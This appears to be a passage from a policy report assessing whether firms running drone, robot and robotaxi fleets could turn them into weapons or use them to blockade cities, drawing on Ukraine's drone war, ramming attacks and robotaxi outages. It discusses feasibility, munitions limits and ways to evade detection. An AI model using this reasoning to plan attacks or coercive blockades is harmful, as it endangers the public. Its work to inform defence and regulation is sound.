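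Some Russian pilots have used FPV drones to hunt civilians in southern Ukraine, often enough that the practice is known as "human safari". The Institute for the Study of War notes that a United Nations inquiry concluded these tactics amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity. Such hunting requires pilots who will attack a person they can see is a civilian, but it does not depend on mass production or on beating an army's defences.

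### The June 2025 strike on Russian air bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from lorries parked near four Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the price of each drone at $600 to $1,000, so all 117 cost at most about $117,000. The security service's *June 1, 2025* claims 41 aircraft destroyed and more than $7 billion in damage. Russia admits 11 losses and $26 million in damage, according to TechRadar's *One year ago, Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb*, but even that sum is more than 200 times the price of the drones.

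The rest of Operation Spiderweb was expensive, and preparation took more than 18 months. Operatives studied the targets closely, smuggled about 150 drones and 300 explosive payloads into Russia, hired Russian drivers who did not know what they were carrying, and got their own people out before the launch. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that a strike on a fifth base failed because munitions exploded on the way there.

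Surprise and closeness to the targets explain much of the operation's success. If each destroyed aircraft took one successful drone, about a third of the drones succeeded by Ukraine's count and about a tenth by Russia's. The lorries had carried the drones past Russia's air defences before launch. A delivery company has this advantage without any smuggling, because its drones are lawfully inside the city, a few minutes' flight from almost everything in it, and nobody finds them suspicious. It has a lawful equivalent for every part of the operation except the 300 payloads.

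### What a delivery network has and lacks

Ukrainian troops use the same heavy multirotor military drones, known as night bombers, to attack Russian positions and to fly ammunition, food and water to trenches that lorries can't reach. The drones carry up to 15 kg for up to 40 km, according to Molloy.

Civilian delivery drones carry less. The Zipline figures below come from the company's fact sheet and from *Zipline* (2026), a profile in the trade publication DroneXL. The profile also gives the payloads of Wing's two models. The Amazon figures come from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

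| Aircraft | Payload | Range | Cruising speed | Launches from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zipline Platform 2 | 3.6 kg | 16 km radius, or 39 km one way | 113 km/h; 76 km/h in FAA filings | Docks at shops, laboratories and warehouses | Zipline; DroneXL |
| Zipline Platform 1 | 1.8 kg | Over 190 km round trip | 97 km/h | Zipline's own hubs | Zipline |
| Amazon MK30 | 2.3 kg | 12 km | 117 km/h | Amazon's own sites | FAA |
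| Wing, two models | 1.0–1.2 kg and 2.3–3.0 kg | About 10 km radius (smaller model) | About 105 km/h (smaller model) | Mostly shop car parks | DroneXL for payload; Wing for the rest |

On paper, Zipline's newer aircraft is good enough to use as a weapon. It has about the same range as a night-bomber drone and a quarter of the payload. It is also faster than the FPV drones that one Ukrainian soldier described trying to shoot down, which flew at about 60 km/h. Even a small payload could be lethal, since Islamic State killed people with small munitions.

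Zipline told DroneXL in written answers in September 2026 that none of its flights has a live video feed or joystick piloting, and that its cameras can't pan, tilt or zoom. A firm with such a fleet wouldn't have to train pilots, who were among the scarcest things an armed group needed. The network is good at reaching addresses, but nobody could steer one of its drones at a moving person or vehicle, which is most of what FPV pilots do.

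A software update can change how a drone flies without any new hardware. One of Zipline's founders described an update that did this and cut 48 seconds from the median trip. An update could also deliver hostile instructions, although it couldn't make a fixed camera swivel.

Delivery drones are also designed to end a flight when something goes wrong. DroneXL reports that a Zipline aircraft runs over 500 safety checks a second, and if it can't resolve a problem, it stops its propellers and descends by parachute. Two landed this way in Texas in the summer of 2026, one on a residential street and one on a highway. A jammed delivery drone would probably turn back or land, but a military drone needs to keep flying. The firm could rewrite those rules, but it would have to test the new ones against real jamming, and American law forbids private companies to operate jammers.

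A firm would have less trouble repairing its drones. Delivery companies already employ technicians and keep spare aircraft, and Zipline (2025) announced a factory expansion meant to let it build up to 15,000 aircraft a year. The firm would have only some of the intelligence it needed. It knows its customers' addresses but has no ready way to find an official who has moved to a safe place.

A drone delivery fleet's launch sites are a weakness, because the authorities know where they are and police trying to stop the flights could start there. Zipline operates from more than 30 sites in the United States. According to the FAA, a draft approval for Amazon in the Tampa area would restrict its drones to six named sites.

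### A delivery fleet against a month in Ukraine

Regulatory filings can be used to estimate roughly how many aircraft a large future delivery fleet would have. Zipline is seeking approval for up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson, according to *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona* (Walsh, 2026). That is more than twenty times its current worldwide rate, based on the company's statement that it makes a delivery every 15 seconds.

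Its existing approval for Dallas-Fort Worth allows up to 20 docks and 400 flights a day at each site, or 20 flights per dock. At that rate, 130,000 daily flights would need 6,500 docks, and 6,500 aircraft if each dock had one.

Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. The whole Arizona fleet equals about 3% of that, or roughly one day's supply. The planned factory could add 1,250 aircraft a month at full output, which Ukraine would use in less than five hours. A delivery company therefore could not fight a war like Ukraine's.

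Counting flights instead of drones changes the answer, because most FPV drones fly only once and a delivery drone can fly repeatedly. If nobody shot at it, the Arizona fleet would make 3.9 million flights a month, nearly twenty times the number of drones Ukraine used. But losses would quickly reduce that number. If one flight in ten ended in a loss, a far lower rate than for Ukraine's long-range drones, the fleet would shrink from 6,500 aircraft to about 800 in a single day of 20 flights each.

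A city with no defence against drones would face something between these two extremes, at least for the first few hours. During that time, the firm would have far more flights available than harmful payloads to carry on them.

### Munitions as a limit and a warning sign

A reusable drone can fly twenty times in a day, but it needs a new munition for each attack. Arming every flight in a full day's schedule in Arizona would take 130,000 munitions, compared with the 300 that Ukraine's security service smuggled for its strike on the air bases.

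Munitions are also much harder for a company to obtain than drones. Anyone can buy a drone, and a delivery firm can order thousands without explaining why. Most governments license explosives, restrict where owners may store them, and require dealers to record who bought them. A mining company can satisfy those rules easily, but a food delivery company would have to explain why it needed explosives. A company could avoid dealers by making munitions in secret, but it would need chemists and premises, and the attempt could easily fail. Even Ukraine's security service lost one of its five strikes because munitions went off early.

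The limit is not absolute. Rassler reports that when Islamic State ran short of one material for its bombs, it used another. Delivery drones can also be heavy enough to injure someone without carrying anything. Amazon's weighs up to 38 kg at take-off. But each attempt uses up an aircraft, and a drone used this way is a poor substitute for a car, which weighs some fifty times as much and is already on the road.

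To detect preparations for a large armed drone attack, the authorities should watch for signs that someone is acquiring and storing explosives. A hostile change to a fleet's software might leave no outward trace until the drones took off. Remote ID, the signal by which a drone reports its identity and position in flight, would show where an aircraft was going but not what it carried. Explosives in quantity leave more signs, and earlier ones, such as a licence application, a supplier's records, a guarded store, new staff with military experience, or perhaps an accident. Each involves people outside the small group giving the orders, and some of them have a legal duty to report. Preparations to arm drones are therefore much less likely to stay hidden than preparations that require only new instructions to the machines.

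The chance of detecting the munitions depends on who is looking and how many there are. Russia's security services missed 300 payloads in wartime, but a state intelligence agency had smuggled those in, and a delivery firm would be trying this for the first time. A firm would need only a handful of munitions to frighten one official, and an inspector could easily miss that few. Investigators might then learn of the plan only from the wreckage. Field researchers in Iraq worked from such evidence when they recovered nine of Islamic State's quadcopters and used the serial numbers to identify some of the sellers.

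## Using ground robots, humanoids and driverless vehicles as weapons

Most ground robots, like delivery drones, can do little harm without a weapon, and a civilian firm has no weapons to put on them. Driverless cars are the exception, because a car is already heavy and fast enough to kill. The first premise, convertibility, therefore holds better for driverless cars than for most ground robots.

### Four-legged and wheeled robots

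In July 2016 a gunman who had shot dead five police officers in Dallas barricaded himself in a college building. When negotiations failed, the police sent in a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive charge and set it off beside him. They were the first police to kill a suspect with a robot, according to *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022). The police chief, David Brown, said officers had improvised the plan in 15 or 20 minutes.

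The police could turn the robot into a weapon so quickly because they already had the harder parts: explosives, people trained to handle them, an operator to steer the robot, and legal authority to use deadly force. A grocery delivery firm has robots that can carry things, but it has none of these.

Armies have put guns on four-legged robots, or robot dogs. In September 2024 the US Army tested a Vision 60, made by the American firm Ghost Robotics, with a rifle on a rotating turret. The robot fired at several static targets in Saudi Arabia, according to Military.com's *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (2024). The Marine Corps has tried similar robots with a remotely operated gun and an anti-tank rocket launcher. An Army spokesman cautioned that such demonstrations don't necessarily lead to formal programmes. China's army has the Robot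 Wolf, which can carry small missiles and grenade launchers. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and security risks, reports that Chinese state television showed the robot in urban warfare drills in March 2026 and said it could find and aim at targets by itself, leaving a human to decide whether to fire.

Those robots come from military suppliers, so they reveal little about converting civilian ones. Unitree's robots are better evidence because anyone can buy them. According to a Reuters investigation by Martina, US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 in September 2023, and Chinese state television has shown a modified Unitree B1 firing a rifle. The rifle appeared at a joint exercise with Cambodia in May 2024. China brought two robot dogs to that exercise, weighing about 15 kg and 50 kg, and the smaller could run for two to four hours on a charge (figures from Janes,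 citing Chinese television). In the summer of 2026, an armed version of a newer Unitree model with wheels on its legs appeared at military drills in Mongolia (Udinmwen, 2026, *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*).

A shop-bought robot can evidently carry a gun. Price is no obstacle, since Unitree's Go2 costs $1,600, compared with $165,000 or more for a Vision 60. But in each of these cases an army supplied the weapon, and only one or two robots appeared. Martina notes that walking robots are not yet widely used on battlefields. Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, but these, like its humanoids, belong to many different owners.

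Most ground robots used in combat so far run on wheels or tracks. Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, over four times as many as in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). Much of this work is carrying supplies or evacuating the wounded. The robots had made 112,000 such trips that year by early September (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Complete 112,000 Logistics and Evacuation Missions in 2026*). Some robots carry explosives into Russian positions and are destroyed in the blast, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point.

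Ukraine has also attacked with robots alone. Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, reports that in December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade captured Russian positions near Lyptsi using machine-gun robots and aerial drones, without sending soldiers onto the battlefield. In a later assault near Lyman, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots, some with grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons, according to Russian sources cited in Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Russian drones beat them back, according to Axe (2026) in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*.

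The robots at Lyptsi still needed trained soldiers to steer them from a distance. Severini says most such systems need a constant wireless link, which jamming can break. Both armies now use fibre-optic cables instead, which limits the robots' range and mobility. Rough ground is also a problem. A Ukrainian charity director told the Lowy Institute that Ukraine will have to dig wider and smoother trenches so that its robots can get through them.

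Losses are high, but nobody has a firm figure. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, yet its General Staff lists only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The two counts must measure different things, perhaps because a robot that has been hit can sometimes be repaired.

Ground robots can operate more easily in a city than on a trench line, because a city has smooth pavements, a mobile phone network and usually no jamming. But the civilian robots there are much weaker than military ones. Starship and Serve have about 4,700 pavement robots between them. Ukraine ordered more than 22,000 ground robots in the first seven months of 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*, so the two companies' fleets equal about six weeks of its orders. An adult can tip a pavement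 robot over, and without explosives these robots could do little more than trip people or get in their way.

### Humanoids

A humanoid with good enough hands could use tools and weapons made for people, without a special mount. If humanoids reach that point, they will be the easiest robots to turn into weapons. There is little evidence that they are close, and some of it is fake. The German broadcaster DW found that a video of Unitree humanoids in a shooting drill, which drew more than 1.5 million views in a single post, was made with AI.

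The Phantom, a humanoid robot from the Californian start-up Foundation, is one real candidate for military use. TIME magazine reported that Foundation sent two of them to Ukraine in February 2026, initially to help with reconnaissance. Ukraine's army has strong reason to replace soldiers with machines, but so far it has spent its money on wheeled and tracked robots, which it has ordered by the thousand.

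Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, described the Phantom's limits in a late 2025 interview (Koetsier, *Terminator?*). The robot stands 1.75 metres tall and weighs 80 kg. It works three shifts a day in a car plant while plugged into a power supply. Its hands can open and close to pick up large parts, but its fingers can't move independently. Pathak said he would not have children near it, because a heavy robot can fall on someone when its electronics fail. He had an incentive to make the Phantom sound capable, so these admissions are more believable than his plan to build 10,000 in 2026.

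Humanoids cannot run for long on battery power. Unitree says its G1 lasts about two hours on a charge, so a firm that sent humanoids to hold a building would have to start replacing them after roughly that time.

Balance is improving much faster. The winning robot in Beijing's half-marathon for humanoids took two hours and 40 minutes in April 2025, with three battery changes. A year later the winner finished in just over 50 minutes, faster than the human world record. Running a marked course with support staff nearby is easier than facing a crowd that pushes back, but people may soon be unable to rely on humanoids falling over. Hands are changing too, and Boston Dynamics gave its Atlas humanoid new four-fingered ones in the autumn of 2026, according to Newsroom America.

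Humanoids can already hurt someone within reach. In November 2025, a former head of product safety at Figure alleged in a lawsuit that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure called the allegations false and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Humanoids are dangerous in the same way as industrial machinery, and people can walk away from them. A firm would need hundreds of humanoids all working on the same day to threaten a neighbourhood, and no firm is known to run that many in public places.

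### Driverless cars

An ordinary car can kill dozens of people. In November 2024 a man drove an SUV into people exercising at a sports centre in Zhuhai, in southern China, and killed 35. A driver in a rented pickup killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, and another driver killed 11 at a street festival in Vancouver that April. In Nice in July 2016 a driver killed 86, but he used a 19-tonne lorry, roughly nine times as heavy as a robotaxi. These are extreme cases, and many ramming attacks kill nobody. But none of the attackers had to get hold of a weapon or modify the vehicle.

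They did need a driver who was willing to kill and to be caught or shot. A robotaxi has no driver, but its software is very good at avoiding people. Waymo's researchers found that in 56.7 million miles its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had.

Automatic braking has already saved lives in a deliberate attack. When a man drove a stolen lorry into a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016, the lorry stopped after 70 or 80 metres, and German investigators concluded that its automatic brakes were responsible. The brakes worked against the driver's wishes because someone else had designed and installed them. Twelve people died at the scene, far fewer than in the Nice attack, where the lorry went on for more than a kilometre.

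A robotaxi firm controls the software that brakes its cars, so collision avoidance protects the public much better from a bad driver or a careless dispatcher than from the company's leaders. Uber has already disabled one such system, to stop it from interfering with Uber's own driving software. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the built-in emergency braking on Uber's Volvo test car was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The board was investigating a crash in March 2018, when the car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

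Neither dispatch nor remote assistance normally steers the cars, so an executive could not turn them into weapons with a single command. Vermeer and colleagues imagine hijackers instructing driverless cars to cause collisions. To do the same, the owner would need different driving software and engineers willing to write, test and release it. This would be a substantial project, because avoiding people is part of nearly everything the present software has learned to do. The cars need no new parts, so the obstacle is the number of people who would have to cooperate.

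Speed limits have the same weakness. Software keeps a robotaxi to the limit, but its motor can drive it much faster. Tefft (2011), in a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, estimated that the average pedestrian has about a 10% chance of dying when a car hits them at 23 mph, 50% at 42 mph and 90% at 58 mph. A motor that could not drive the car faster than 25 mph would limit the harm whatever the software did, but the car would be useless on motorways, where Waymo now carries passengers.

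Passengers are also a weak safeguard. A firm might hesitate to crash a car with a customer inside, and a passenger could call the police, but the firm could use empty cars. A passenger can ask the car to pull over, but the request goes through the firm's software, and a Cybercab has no pedals or steering wheel. Vermeer and colleagues point out that the passenger might even be the target, since a hijacked car could be carrying a particular person or their family. The firm could target someone more easily than a hijacker could, because it knows who has booked which car.

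The remaining defenses are mostly outside the car. Many cities have put bollards around squares and markets since 2016, and these stop a robotaxi as well as they stop a human-driven car.

### Warehouse robots

Amazon's fleet of a million robots is the largest and the hardest to convert into weapons. Its standard robots navigate by reading codes on the warehouse floor, so they could not locate themselves outside. Their small wheels and low clearance suit smooth concrete, but they would get stuck at a kerb. They also have to return often to chargers inside the building, and they cannot recognise traffic. A newer model can move among workers without a fence, but it is also for indoor use.

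New software could not fix most of this, because a firm would have to replace the wheels, sensors and body. The people at risk are those inside the warehouse, where the robots lift racks weighing hundreds of kilograms. Amazon normally fences the robots off and gives workers who enter the area a vest that makes nearby robots slow down or stop. During a dispute, a firm could use the robots to block or frighten its own staff, although locking the doors would be easier.

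### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022 the robot makers Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree promised not to arm their machines, according to Robotics and Automation News' *Open letter*. In the text, Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, the firms pledge not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to support others in doing so. They also promise to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that would reduce the risk. They say they do not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

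The promise covers a small share of the machines discussed in this report. It applies to general-purpose robots, which do not include robotaxis, and no robotaxi or drone-delivery company was among the six that made it. Ghost Robotics was not among them either, and the Army later armed its Vision 60 robot.

The letter sets no penalty and assigns nobody to check compliance, so enforcement depends on each firm's contracts. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) voids the warranty on Spot, the company's four-legged robot, if a customer uses it as a weapon or to harm or intimidate a person or animal. Including intimidation is useful because a robot can intimidate people without carrying a gun. But losing the warranty probably won't matter much to a buyer who has mounted a rifle on the robot.

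Unitree robots have appeared with weapons both before and after the letter. Three months before it, a video showed one firing a gun, reportedly fitted by a Russian hoverbike maker, and Military Times (2022) doubted that anyone would keep the letter's promise. The Marines' rocket launcher, the rifle in Cambodia and the armed robot in Mongolia all came after the letter. In July 2025, Unitree machines also carried rifles and rocket launchers in a military training exercise at a Chinese vocational college, according to ThreatBeat.

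Unitree says third parties made all such modifications. According to the NZ Herald, it also says it does not sell to China's military, and it is not known how the army got its robot. Unitree's denial may well be true, since anyone can buy a $1,600 robot without saying what it is for. But a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) describes sales to two Chinese universities known for missile and weapons research, which are harder to reconcile with Unitree's promise to review customers. Kharon also links Unitree to the maker of the Robot Wolf, but only through a company that has agreements with both, which is weak evidence that Unitree helped build a weapon.

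Unitree may therefore have kept its promise even though its robots carried guns. The pledge limits what a maker does, and a mass-market maker has little control over what happens after a sale. An operator that keeps its machines has that control, but the pledge would hardly stop one that planned to coerce people. Firms can also change their policies. The chief executive of Skydio, a leading supplier of drones to American police, has said that the company was wrong to give the impression that it would prevent the military from arming its drones, according to the digital-rights group EFF. EFF argues that whether American police arm their drones depends more on such company policies than on law. For robots, however, San Francisco has set a rule of its own. In 2022 it allowed its police to kill with them, then reversed the decision within days and became the first city to ban the practice.

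### RAND's minimum-function rule and weapons ban

Vermeer and colleagues propose two stronger measures. The first applies least functionality, a principle from computer security. A robot should have only the hardware and software its job requires, and regulators should ask its maker to justify anything more. A robot that doesn't need to grip things would have no hands. Its motors would be no stronger than its job requires, and it would have too little computing power to run an advanced AI model unless the job needed one.

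Like any physical limit, this would restrain an owner as well as a hijacker. Warehouse robots already come close to meeting it because of cost, and they are the hardest to misuse outdoors. The principle helps much less with cars, because a taxi has to be heavy enough to carry people safely and fast enough to keep up with traffic, and that weight and speed make it dangerous. It also conflicts with the business model for humanoids, since customers want a robot that can do many jobs. Vermeer and colleagues accept that the same capabilities make a robot both useful and harmful, and they recommend restrictions that vary with where the robot works.

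Their second proposal is to ban civilian and commercial robots from carrying weapons. Its main benefit would be to make preparation itself an offence, so an inspector who found a gun mount on a delivery robot would not have to prove what the firm meant to do with it. Vermeer and colleagues doubt that such bans are easy to enforce, because rogue builders would ignore them, lawful firms might design around the wording, and there could be too many robots to inspect. That objection is stronger for robots scattered among thousands of buyers than for a large fleet, whose operator has known depots and could lose its permits.

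A weapons ban is worth having for four-legged robots and, before long, for humanoids. It would do nothing about driverless cars, which can kill people without being armed.

| Machine | Harm possible now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robots | Intimidating or filming people; shooting, after an army has fitted a gun | Weapons, trained operators, long battery life, and a large fleet under one firm |
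| Pavement delivery robots | Tripping people or getting in their way | Speed, strength, and any weapon to carry |
| Humanoids | Injuring someone within reach | Long battery life, dexterous hands, reliability, and a large fleet in public places |
| Robotaxis | Killing or injuring people in collisions, if the firm changed the driving software | Engineers willing to write, test and release that software |
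| Warehouse robots | Injuring or blocking workers inside the building | Wheels, sensors and navigation that work outdoors |

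## Blocking streets and withdrawing service

A robotaxi can block a street just by stopping, as robotaxis already do by accident, whereas it would need new driving software to run someone down on purpose. No operator seems to have deliberately blocked a city's streets, so the best evidence of what a blockade could do comes from three breakdowns, two in San Francisco and one in Wuhan.

### The San Francisco blackout

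On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that at about 5 pm requests for confirmation began to arrive faster than staff could handle them, which left some cars waiting at junctions. At about 5:55 pm the company suspended the service and began parking its cars or calling them back to depots.

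Waymo reports that 829 of its robotaxis spent some time in the area without power between noon and 11 pm, and that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, but it evidently counted stops as cars. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city at the time, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and only a little over 1,200 around San Francisco the following September.

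The count of 1,593 stops overstates the obstruction, because it may include ordinary waits in traffic. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Crews or first responders had to retrieve the car in the rest, at least 63 by SFCTA's count, and some of those cars had already parked out of the way.

A few badly placed cars did most of the serious harm. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed also on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes three cases. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm encountered a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo completely blocked Grant Avenue and delayed a crew on its way to a fire. A third stood in the road near the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it before more units could get through. This last case happened around 2:20 pm, well before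 the backlog of requests, so a shortage of remote workers doesn't explain everything that went wrong.

The agency found 42 reports that gave a location, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved Waymos blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle waited 41 minutes. The true numbers are probably higher, since staff had more urgent work than writing reports during the emergency.

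Clearing the streets took hours, even though Waymo wanted them clear. The company directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Reports of obstruction peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was more a failure of Waymo's management of the cars than of their software, and that the company should have suspended service sooner.

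Waymo has since changed its system so that it can mark a region as blacked out, and cars there no longer need to request help at every dark traffic light. A manager told city supervisors that "we can now communicate to the fleet" in a regional outage (Frances Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The change makes another accident of this kind less likely. It also lets the firm more quickly alter how every car in a district behaves, an ability that would be as useful to a firm with worse intentions as it is in a blackout.

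### The Wuhan outage

At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that Apollo Go robotaxis had stopped in the road, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). AP (2026) reported that some cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, so passengers were afraid to get out even though the doors opened.

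The police reported no injuries. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) says that videos showed other vehicles hitting the stalled cars from behind. Neither Baidu nor the police seem to have said when the last car left the road, so the best available guide to how long the stoppage lasted is one passenger's twenty-minute journey, which took nearly two hours.

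The official explanation was only a "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought that the cars had probably lost their connection to Baidu's servers, because a fault in the driving software would be unlikely to stop so many at once. An automated message in one car also mentioned a network issue. Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states as fact that the cars lost their connection and that this triggered a safety routine that halted each one where it was, but it cites no official source.

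If this explanation is right, obstruction is even easier than it looked. A robotaxi steers and brakes without help from a server, but these cars apparently would not keep going without a connection, so their operator could stop the fleet without rewriting any driving software. A draft Chinese standard completed in June would require cars to cope by themselves when communications fail. This would help in another accident, but not if an operator ordered its cars to stop.

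Reports disagree about when the service resumed. Baidu's customer service told Wang's publication that it already had, and TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) described a gradual return. But on 9 July Ifeng reported that the service had been suspended since 1 April and that most of the cars were under covers in remote car parks. The later account is more believable because it describes where the cars were 100 days later. Baidu therefore seems to have lost more than three months of business in one of its main cities after one evening's failure.

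### Flat batteries on the Fourth of July

San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks in 2026 drew thousands of people to the area around the Golden Gate Bridge. More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Others stopped in traffic lanes after the show and blocked shuttle buses. In KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4*, drivers said they were still at a standstill after 1:30 am. The Waymos weren't responsible for all of the delay, because so many people leaving at once would have caused a jam anyway.

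Several of the cars ran out of charge and crews had to tow them, Popa reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026). Waymo said the batteries died while the cars were stuck in heavy traffic, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026).

A car with a flat battery can still block a street, since it weighs about two tonnes and can no longer drive away. But flat batteries weaken the firm's bargaining position, because it can't promise to clear the street in return for a concession. The firm would have to reach an agreement before the batteries ran down, or keep rotating cars through depots that the police could close.

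Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, said that when the first Waymo in a line can't handle a situation, the cars behind it stop too. A blockade might therefore hold up many more robotaxis than the firm had assigned to it, including some carrying passengers.

### From breakdown to blockade

A deliberate stop could cause more disruption than these accidents, in which the cars stopped wherever they happened to be. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) simulated what happens when hackers disable many cars at once. They used percolation theory, the mathematics of when scattered points join up into a connected path. A few disabled cars on a wide road leave gaps that traffic can use, but as the number grows, some are more likely to form a line across every lane. The researchers used the density of disabled cars to estimate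 which roads would close, and applied this method to Manhattan's streets.

Waymo's cars were far from that kind of saturation during San Francisco's blackout. Even if all 829 had been in the affected area at once, there would have been only about 50 per square mile. But density matters much less when someone can choose where the cars go. Four cars side by side close a four-lane street, and a firm that knew the city's traffic as well as Waymo does would know which streets matter most.

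Removing the cars would also be harder if the firm refused to help. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a stray robotaxi with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker, and the company either moves the car remotely or releases control so a firefighter can drive it. Nearly all of this depends on the company's cooperation. Since July 2026, California has required operators to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to Newser's *California Will Start Ticketing Driverless Cars*, but a hostile firm could answer in time and still refuse to move the cars.

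The city would then have to tow the cars. If it had 50 tow trucks that could each remove two cars an hour, clearing 1,200 cars would take 12 hours, or longer if the trucks got caught in the same jam. A blockade by the whole local fleet would probably last about a day. It could disrupt a vote, and people could die waiting for ambulances. But the government would outlast the blockade, and the firm would lose each car as the city towed it.

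In other respects the accidents probably overstate the danger. The December breakdown came when the city was already struggling, with emergency calls about 40% above average. The authorities also treated Waymo as a partner in difficulty. If the company had issued a demand, they would have had reason to raid its depots or arrest its managers.

Nobody made a demand of a city or ordered employees to block ambulances, so the accidents can't show whether a city would give in or whether employees would obey.

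It might also be difficult to tell a deliberate stop from a breakdown, because the firm owns the records that would settle the question. Waymo at first kept the number of stoppages confidential, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. It released the total three weeks later, but at a hearing in March its representatives still would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic. A firm could use this secrecy to punish a city while blaming a glitch. Extracting a concession this way would be harder, because the city would have to understand that the supposed glitch was a threat.

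Even unintentional failures can lead regulators to restrict operators. China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits after the Wuhan outage (S&P Global, *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*), and California has since banned Waymo from freeways (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Regulators do not always react so strongly, though. California's regulator approved Waymo's 18-county expansion six weeks after the July jam (Huneycutt, 2026).

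### Uber and Lyft leave Austin

A firm can also pressure a city by withdrawing its cars. Uber and Lyft, whose cars had human drivers, did this in Austin, Texas, in 2016. The city council had voted the previous December to require fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. The two companies spent more than $8 million on a referendum to replace the rule, and lost it on 7 May with about 44% of the vote. Two days later both stopped operating in the city, leaving roughly 10,000 drivers to find other work.

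Austin coped fairly well. Several smaller ride-hailing services moved in within weeks, and local technology entrepreneurs set up a non-profit one, RideAustin. Robert Hampshire of the University of Michigan and colleagues surveyed people who had used Uber or Lyft and found that about two fifths had switched to a rival service and slightly more had gone back to driving themselves.

The council kept its fingerprint rule after Uber and Lyft left, but in May 2017 Texas passed a law that put ride-hailing under state control and overrode local rules like Austin's. Both companies returned as soon as the governor signed it. Their departure may have helped by giving legislators a grievance to cite. But the companies also lobbied hard for the law and had similar disputes in other Texas cities, so it might well have passed if they had stayed. They won through lobbying rather than by withdrawing service,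 and any large firm can lobby without a fleet.

In California, the state already has the powers that Texas took from Austin. San Francisco's mayor has little authority over driverless cars, according to KQED, and had to write to the state's transport secretary after the July jam to ask for stricter rules. If a firm threatened to leave San Francisco, its departure would hurt residents whose mayor couldn't give the firm what it wanted, so the threat would work only if the state cared enough to step in.

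Another reason Austin is an imperfect guide to robotaxis is that its drivers stayed in the city when Uber and Lyft left. They owned their cars, so they could start working for a rival within days. When a robotaxi operator leaves, it takes its cars or locks them in a depot. A replacement has to bring its own vehicles, find places to charge them, test them on local streets and get permits. A city that relied on one robotaxi firm would therefore take much longer to recover than Austin did.

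No American city seems close to that degree of reliance. Waymo told the regulator that it provided tens of thousands of paid driverless trips a day in California, a state of about 39 million people. During the blackout, San Francisco's mayor asked the company to take its cars off the streets, so a threat to withdraw them would not have put pressure on the city.

### Disabling machines from a distance

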